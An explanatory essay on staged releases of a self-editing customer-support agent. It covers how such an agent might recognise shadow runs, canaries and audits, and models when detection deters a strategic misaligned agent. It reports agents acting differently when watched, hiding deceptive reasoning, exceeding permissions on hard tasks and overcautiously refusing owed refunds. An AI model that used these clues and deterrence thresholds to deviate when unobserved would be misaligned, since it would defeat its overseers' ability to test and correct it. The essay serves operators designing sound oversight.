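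Developers treat the problem as unsolved in their recent system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports significantly more verbalised awareness of being tested than in earlier models. OpenAI built a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its permissions when facing a very hard or impossible task. It reports that Astra never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Those figures alone don't show whether Astra behaves better or recognises the test more often. In a September 2026 revision of Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and tells readers to consider the evaluation-awareness findings as well.

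The support company can at least work out how much recognition its canary could tolerate. Suppose the candidate grants wrong refunds in 0.8% of the conversations it takes to be part of a trial, as in the gate's tests, and in 1.5% of the others. The incumbent's rate is 1.0%. With the same error rates as in the earlier canary calculation, the company would need:

| Canary conversations the candidate recognises as a trial | Measured rate of wrong refunds | Conversations needed in each group |
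|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 6,100 |
| 25% | 1.33% | 13,500 |
| 50% | 1.15% | 58,000 |
| 75% | 0.98% | No number is enough, because the candidate looks better than the incumbent |

At 1,000 conversations a day, a six-day canary would have to run for two months if the agent recognised half of the conversations as part of a trial. The company can tolerate the agent occasionally suspecting a trial, but not a clue that reveals the trial in most conversations.

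### What gives each stage away

None of the experiments above put an agent that edits itself through a staged release. The clues in this table are inferences from how each stage works:

| Stage | What the agent might notice | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Simulated tools that answer too quickly or never fail; earlier replies it would not have written; refunds that never appear in later order records | Copy real delays and errors, and keep dates consistent with the saved records | Its decisions have no consequences |
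| Canary | Lower limits, extra approvals, or a version label containing the word "canary" | Use neutral version codes, and enforce limits outside the prompt | The agent sees any limit it reaches |
| Full rollout | Payments on hold after an alarm, or a reviewer's notes in its memory | Choose audits at random after conversations end, and keep the notes elsewhere | The agent may know that audits take place |

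An agent can notice that its actions in a shadow run have no consequences only if it can look back at them. An agent that starts each conversation without memories won't wonder why the order record doesn't show a refund it granted yesterday, though one with a long memory might. The company could show each refund in a simulated order history, but it would then have to keep that history consistent with everything else the customer does.

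The company can check its own shadow run with the method Ahlqvist and colleagues used. It already runs the incumbent both in shadow and in live service, so it can show a fresh copy of the model one transcript of each kind and ask which came from the trial. Using the incumbent for both avoids the differences in style that Li and colleagues found. If the model picks correctly 60% of the time, about 150 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that it does better than guessing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is only guessing. If the model gives reasons, they may also show which tool needs fixing. A result near 50% would suggest that this model can't use these clues to recognize the trial, assuming it answered honestly.

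### Safety limits make a canary recognisable

A canary has real customers and working tools, so it should contain fewer clues than a shadow run. But the operator introduces other clues by adding safeguards to limit harm. If refunds over $50 need a person's approval only during the canary, a single such refund reveals the trial. Removing the approval requirement would make the canary more realistic, but it would also let the candidate do more damage.

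An agent is less likely to notice a limit that its normal behaviour rarely reaches. Suppose one conversation in ten ends in a refund, so the candidate grants about 100 a day. The payment tool could have a cap of 150 that the agent isn't told about and would almost never reach on an ordinary day. A cap of 105 would stop refunds sooner if a loophole suddenly appeared, but a harmless candidate would hit it on nearly three days in ten. Honest customers would have to wait for their money, and the agent would have a clue that it was on trial. The looser cap is better for measuring behaviour, if the company can afford up to 50 extra refunds on a bad day.

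Giving the comparison group the same limits as the canary keeps the comparison fair, but both groups still run under different conditions from ordinary service. If the limits make both versions more careful, the difference between them may shrink during the trial and return when the company lifts the limits. Applying the limits to a changing sample of conversations all year would help, because their presence would no longer be a sign that a new version is on trial.

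Permanent limits avoid the conflict between containment and realism. If no version can look up another customer's orders before, during or after the trial, the agent can't use that restriction to tell whether it is on trial. The company won't learn whether the candidate would reveal data from those orders if it had access, but it doesn't need to know as long as the restriction stays. Containment should take priority over realism for irreversible actions such as disclosure. The approval requirement for large refunds is harder to settle, because the company eventually wants the agent to handle them alone. It could remove that requirement as a separate change with its own trial, instead of assuming that the agent will still behave well without it.

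### An agent that can read its own release records

An ordinary model has no access to decisions about its own release unless someone puts them in its context. An agent that edits its own configuration may be able to read its current files, earlier versions and the reports on rejected changes. If it remembers proposing new refund instructions on Monday and finds them in its prompt on Thursday, it can infer, even if its tools are realistic, that the gate approved them and that a trial is probably under way.

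The records that make rollback possible can also reveal to the agent that it is on trial. An agent that reads the configuration hashes stored with its memories can see when the configuration changed. If it can also read the trial log, it can find the start date, the share of traffic and perhaps the limits at which the change would be withdrawn.

The company should therefore store the hashes where its own software can read them but the serving agent can't. It can also separate the process that proposes changes from the one that talks to customers, much as LinkedIn does. The proposing process still needs some feedback, but that feedback can describe the mistake without including the trial's dates, traffic shares or version labels.

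Separating the proposing process from the serving agent doesn't fully prevent the agent from behaving differently on trial, because the proposing process writes the agent's instructions. It could include a rule to apply the policy strictly whenever the payment tool answers immediately. The rule is visible at the gate, but a reviewer might take it for a sensible precaution against a faulty tool. The company should ask why the condition is there, and test the candidate with both fast and slow responses before letting it into the canary.

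## Does acceptance that is never final change what an agent does?

An instruction to follow the policy strictly only under test conditions is useful only if the test ends. Under provisional acceptance, the company can audit any conversation and withdraw the change at any time, so it may never be safe for the agent to behave differently. Researchers disagree about how much this would achieve with strategic agents, which choose their actions according to the likely consequences. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent doesn't need consciousness or real desires, and only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically.

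### The case for yes

If every real task might be audited, an agent that behaves well whenever someone may be checking must always behave well. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models this idea mathematically. In the model, an operator tests an agent that may be misaligned, meaning it prefers an action the operator doesn't want. If the agent can recognise the tests, it passes them all and misbehaves afterwards. The operator therefore makes tests and real work look the same, and erases the agent's memory between tasks.

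The agent now has to behave in the same way on every task. If it always misbehaves, it fails the tests, and if it never does, it gains nothing from passing, so its best plan is to misbehave occasionally. The operator benefits because some misaligned agents give themselves away during testing (screening) and the rest behave well most of the time in service (disciplining).

Kovařík and colleagues give an example with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real tasks, in which a single bad action during testing leads to rejection. If the agent is indifferent between being rejected and behaving well, its best plan is to misbehave on about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it misbehaves on about 10 of the real tasks. An agent that recognised the tests could misbehave on all 10,000 real tasks.

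Provisional acceptance adds checks that continue while the agent is in use, which limits the damage further. If these checks have a 1% chance of detecting each bad action, the company will miss 99 on average before it catches one and withdraws the agent. If the company tested only before release, bad actions would keep accumulating for as long as the agent was in use.

Auditing real conversations also deals with the problem that agents often find clues to whether they are being tested, which is a weak point in the theory. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests if every clue the agent might see in real work also appears in tests with some minimum probability. Invented tests may not meet this condition, but random audits do if the company picks the conversations after they end, because until then nothing distinguishes an audited conversation from any other.

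Under this approach, an agent may suspect a test even when it is doing ordinary work. In an online comment, Ivanov, who published the LURE tests built from real agent sessions, calls such suspicion "an acceptable byproduct" of making tests indistinguishable from real use, which makes their results informative. *A framework for eval awareness* suggests that a misaligned model unsure whether it is being tested may act as though it is, to avoid being caught. That is a problem for a test if the model later becomes sure that it is in real use, but if the uncertainty lasts throughout its service, the caution should last too.

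The threat of withdrawal also has to be credible. In the model of Chen and colleagues, screening works even if the operator can't commit in advance, but the operator loses the extra benefit of disciplining. If the operator gained enough from a misaligned agent to prefer keeping it, it would never withdraw the agent, and the agent would have no reason to hold back. A company that can't run its support desk without the agent may be in this position. A tripwire that reverts the agent automatically is one way to make the threat credible.

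Agents that remember their earlier tasks are harder to discipline. The operator can choose the number of tests at random so that these agents can't tell whether a task is a test, but this fails without a binding commitment. Once the last possible test has passed, the agent knows it is in real use, and the operator, expecting it to misbehave then, gains nothing from testing. This argument doesn't apply to an open-ended trial, which has no last test, provided the operator keeps auditing.

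### The case for no

Kovařík argues in *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that a strategic agent cares about how likely an action is to backfire and how much the action would achieve if it didn't, and may not care whether it is in a test. Continued auditing changes how likely the action is to backfire but hardly affects how much it would achieve.

An agent can behave well by default and deviate only when it is confident that the situation is real and the opportunity is large. It doesn't need to recognise tests to do this. If it could identify only 1% of high-stakes situations as real, it could still pass every test and do serious harm in those few. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a version of their model in which the agent sometimes sees something that could only occur in real use. They show that adding tests may then make no difference, because the agent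 behaves perfectly until it sees such a clue.

Audits of real work cover these situations, but only after the agent has acted, and one rare opportunity may be worth more to the agent than everything it would lose by being withdrawn.

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains why such opportunities are hard to eliminate. A test of an untrusted agent has to be safe, so the operator limits the harm the agent can do. To be useful in service, an agent needs some power to affect the world, which also lets it do damage. An agent could therefore use the amount of harm it can do as a clue to whether it is being tested. In a staged release, the operator provides this clue each time it lifts a restriction. When the support agent is first allowed to grant large refunds without approval, it is in a situation that did not occur in any earlier stage.

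Elapsed time can also be a clue. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed the delay, which made detection less likely. Open-ended sampling would catch a delayed change, but a trial of fixed length might not.

Gradually reducing audits creates a similar problem. Heavy audits in the first month and light ones afterwards are a sensible way to find faults, but an agent that knew how long its instructions had been in use could wait until the second month to misbehave. The company could instead vary the audit rate at unpredictable times. The agent would then not know when it was least likely to be caught, although its average chance of being caught would still fall.

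### How much detection deters an agent

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows when the threat of reversion should work. Suppose an agent gains *g* from a deviation that nobody detects. With probability *d*, the company detects the deviation and reverts the agent, which then gains nothing and loses *L*. The deviation is worth

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dL*

to the agent on average. This is negative, and the agent refrains, when

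*d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. The same threshold applies to an agent that keeps deviating until the company catches it, because it succeeds (1 − *d*)/*d* times on average before it loses *L*. At a detection probability of 10%, it succeeds nine times on average, so its expected gain of 9 equals its loss.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions:

| Situation | Detection needed to deter the agent |
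|---|---|
| *g* = 1, *L* = 9 | 10% |
| One act with a very large gain (*g* = 1,000) | 99.1% |
| An agent nearly indifferent to reversion (*L* = 0.01) | 99.0% |
| Five more deviations succeed between detection and reversion | 20% |
| The agent believes that detection is a fifth as likely as it is | 50% |

Irreversible acts are harder to deter than the table suggests, because the agent may keep the gain even if the company detects the act. Deterrence then requires *dL* to exceed *g*, which is impossible if *g* is larger than *L*, even if detection is certain. Slow reversion has a similar effect. If nine more deviations succeed before the reversion takes effect, their gains offset the whole loss, and no rate of detection deters the agent. The operator then has to limit in advance what the agent can do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the risk from a possibly misaligned AI by controlling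 its information and discretion instead of trying to expose it with tests.

The most serious difficulty with an agent that edits itself may be that it doesn't care whether its edits are reverted. In Chen and colleagues' model, an agent that fails isn't deployed at all. But when the support company reverts the refund instructions, the same underlying model keeps running under the old ones, so the agent has lost very little unless it attaches some value to its own edits. Nobody has measured *g* or *L* for an agent like this, so the 10% is an illustration, not a target for the company's audits.

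Even that figure would be hard to reach with random audits. If the company audits 1% of conversations and reviewers recognise half the deviations they read, *d* is 0.5%, which deters the agent only if it loses at least 199 times as much from reversion as it gains from a deviation. To raise *d* to 10%, the company would have to audit 20% of conversations, or 4,000 a day, which would take about 333 hours of reviewing each day. Checking all traffic is a much better deterrent. If a detector flags 90% of disclosures and a person confirms its alarms, *d* is about 90% for that kind of harm.

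If reviewers can't recognise a harm, *d* is zero at any audit rate. In one version of Kovařík and colleagues' model, the agent can serve its own ends in a way that looks exactly like compliance, and a misaligned agent never truly complies. The support agent's equivalent would be a refund with a justification that reviewers always accept.

Deterrence also depends on the agent's estimate of *d*, which may be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where data storage is sensitive, which might conclude that nobody is likely to log or review its actions. If it misbehaves because of that mistaken belief, the operator may catch it, but the threat has failed to prevent the harm. An agent with a long memory could also learn that deviations usually go unpunished.

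The company could tell the agent truthfully that it audits conversations. That might deter some deviations but would also make the agent's good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that a misaligned model may behave well because it believes, correctly or not, that someone is monitoring it, which reduces what developers can learn from releasing it gradually. Permanent suspicion is acceptable as long as the operator maintains it, but the main weakness in Ivanov's position is that the operator can't conclude from a clean record that the agent would behave well without that suspicion.

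### Faults that incentives can't reach

Many configurations fail in live use even though the agent did not behave strategically during testing. *A framework for eval awareness* describes a model that handles a company's security well in a realistic test, where it works alone, but works badly with others once it joins a human team in deployment. The model mistook the test for real work, but the test did not include teamwork. The paper calls this evaluation–deployment mismatch.

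The refund instructions may be a case of this kind. They may cause more wrong refunds because real customers use phrasings that the test customers didn't. If so, the agent isn't weighing *g* against *L*, and a higher chance of detection won't make it more careful. Sampling then helps only by letting the company find the fault and withdraw the instructions.

Sampling doesn't need a minimum audit rate to detect faults. A *d* of 0.5% is a weak deterrent, but with 300 wrong refunds a day it would still find one or two of them. Detection works the same way on an agent that deviates strategically, so an operator can start sampling before it knows which kind of agent it has. However, the operator shouldn't count on deterrence to reduce the number of faults.

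Some evidence suggests that current agents seldom reason about oversight while they work. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent traffic from employees using its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the environment the model was working in. These figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down. Current models can reason this way when prompted. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* reports that in May 2026 Claude, GPT and Gemini all mentioned the risk of failing to recognise a test when asked how they would act if they were misaligned.

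### What repeated filtering leaves behind

Selection can produce an agent that behaves well only when someone is measuring it, even if the agent has no strategy. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they measured the rate of copying during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. This happened without any of them understanding the test, because the ones that happened to slow down while being measured survived.

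An agent that proposes a change every week goes through a similar filter. Suppose that out of 100 proposed changes, 20 have a fault that the company's measures catch 90% of the time, and 5 have a fault that they catch only 10% of the time. If the gate and the trial both use those measures, and each makes its mistakes independently, the numbers that get through are:

| Stage | Faults the measures usually catch | Faults they usually miss | Share usually missed |
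|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| After the gate | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| After the trial | 0.2 | 4.05 | 95% |

The filter is still worth having, since only about 4 of the 25 faulty changes survive it. But nearly all the surviving changes have faults that the company would have trouble finding, and these accumulate as the agent makes more changes. If the rate of detected faults falls, the agent may have improved, or its remaining faults may mostly be the kind that are hard to find.

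Using a different measure in the trial helps more than using the same one again. If the trial used a measure that caught only half of each kind of fault, about 3.25 faulty changes would survive instead of 4.25, even though the new measure is much worse at catching the common faults. The support company could keep one measure, such as a monthly comparison of refunds with the warehouse's records of returned goods, out of the gate and the tripwires. If results on that measure get worse while results on the routine ones improve, the agent's changes are probably exploiting gaps in the routine ones.

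The problem gets worse when an agent's proposals respond to the filter. OpenAI builds new tests from some of the misbehaviour it catches in deployment, and warns that improving models against such tests may keep selecting for models that adjust their behaviour to monitoring. It has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to these tests, though it still thinks they are worth running. Kovařík and colleagues cite a model that was penalised for deceptive reasoning and learned to hide that reasoning but kept the behaviour. That result came from training the model's weights. An agent that rewrites its own prompt after each rejection might change in the same way, but none of these works tests that.

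### What to tell the proposing agent after a reversion

An agent that learns why the company reverted its change can propose a better fix. If it is told only that the refund instructions failed, it might discard a good rule about damaged goods along with the bad one about late parcels, or propose the bad one again in different words. But every explanation also shows the agent what the company measures, and its next proposal may satisfy that measure without fixing the fault.

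Showing the proposing agent conversations does less lasting harm than revealing the measures reviewers use. Under Lonkar's rule for audit sets, the company can't test the agent's next version on conversations the agent has seen, but it gets 20,000 new ones a day. If the agent learns that reviewers check refunds against the delivery date, new conversations won't restore the value of that check.

Even a verdict without reasons gives the agent information, so withholding reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. After fifty weekly verdicts, the agent can compare the changes that survived with those that didn't. Lonkar cites reusable-holdout methods, which allow the same test data to be used repeatedly by controlling how much information each use releases. A company could apply the same idea informally by giving reasons in batches, or only for serious faults.

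The company could reasonably describe the harm to the proposing agent without describing the check that found it. It could say that the new instructions led to refunds for parcels that had arrived on time, and include ten example conversations, which would then be added to the development set. The agent wouldn't learn the tripwire's limit, the audit rate or how the reviewers found the cases. If the harm was a disclosure, a full account of what the agent revealed and to whom is probably worth the loss of secrecy, because a repeat would be much worse than a slightly less informative audit. The company should also have people look for the fault in the next version using a method the explanation didn't mention.

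### The cost of an endless trial

At 200 audits a day and five minutes each, reviewers spend about 6,100 hours a year and read 73,000 customers' conversations. Raising the audit rate to 20% for deterrence would multiply both figures by twenty, bringing the number of conversations read to almost 1.5 million a year. Many customers would object to reviewers reading that many conversations, even if the company removed their names.

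Testing faulty candidates also harms customers. Suppose the agent proposes a change every week, each gets a full week's canary at 5% of traffic, and a quarter of the candidates are as bad as the refund instructions. The canaries would then produce about 455 extra wrong refunds a year. That is a small number, since a single such candidate at full rollout would produce as many in under five days. A permanent comparison group harms customers when the new version is better, because those in the group keep the old one.

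Improvement also slows down, because a company that tests one change at a time, with a full week's canary for each, can test at most 52 changes a year. It would also lose about one in twenty harmless changes to false alarms. An agent that always suspects an audit might also become too cautious and refuse refunds that customers are owed or pass simple cases to a person, which is another reason to review refusals as well as refunds.

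Old configurations take up little storage, so the company can keep every approval revocable indefinitely. Checking changes takes more work, so the company can vary the audits according to risk. A change to the wording of a greeting might need only the general random sample after its canary, while instructions that control money could have extra audits for as long as they are in use. Some sampling has to continue even for the greeting, because a later change can make a harmless line faulty.
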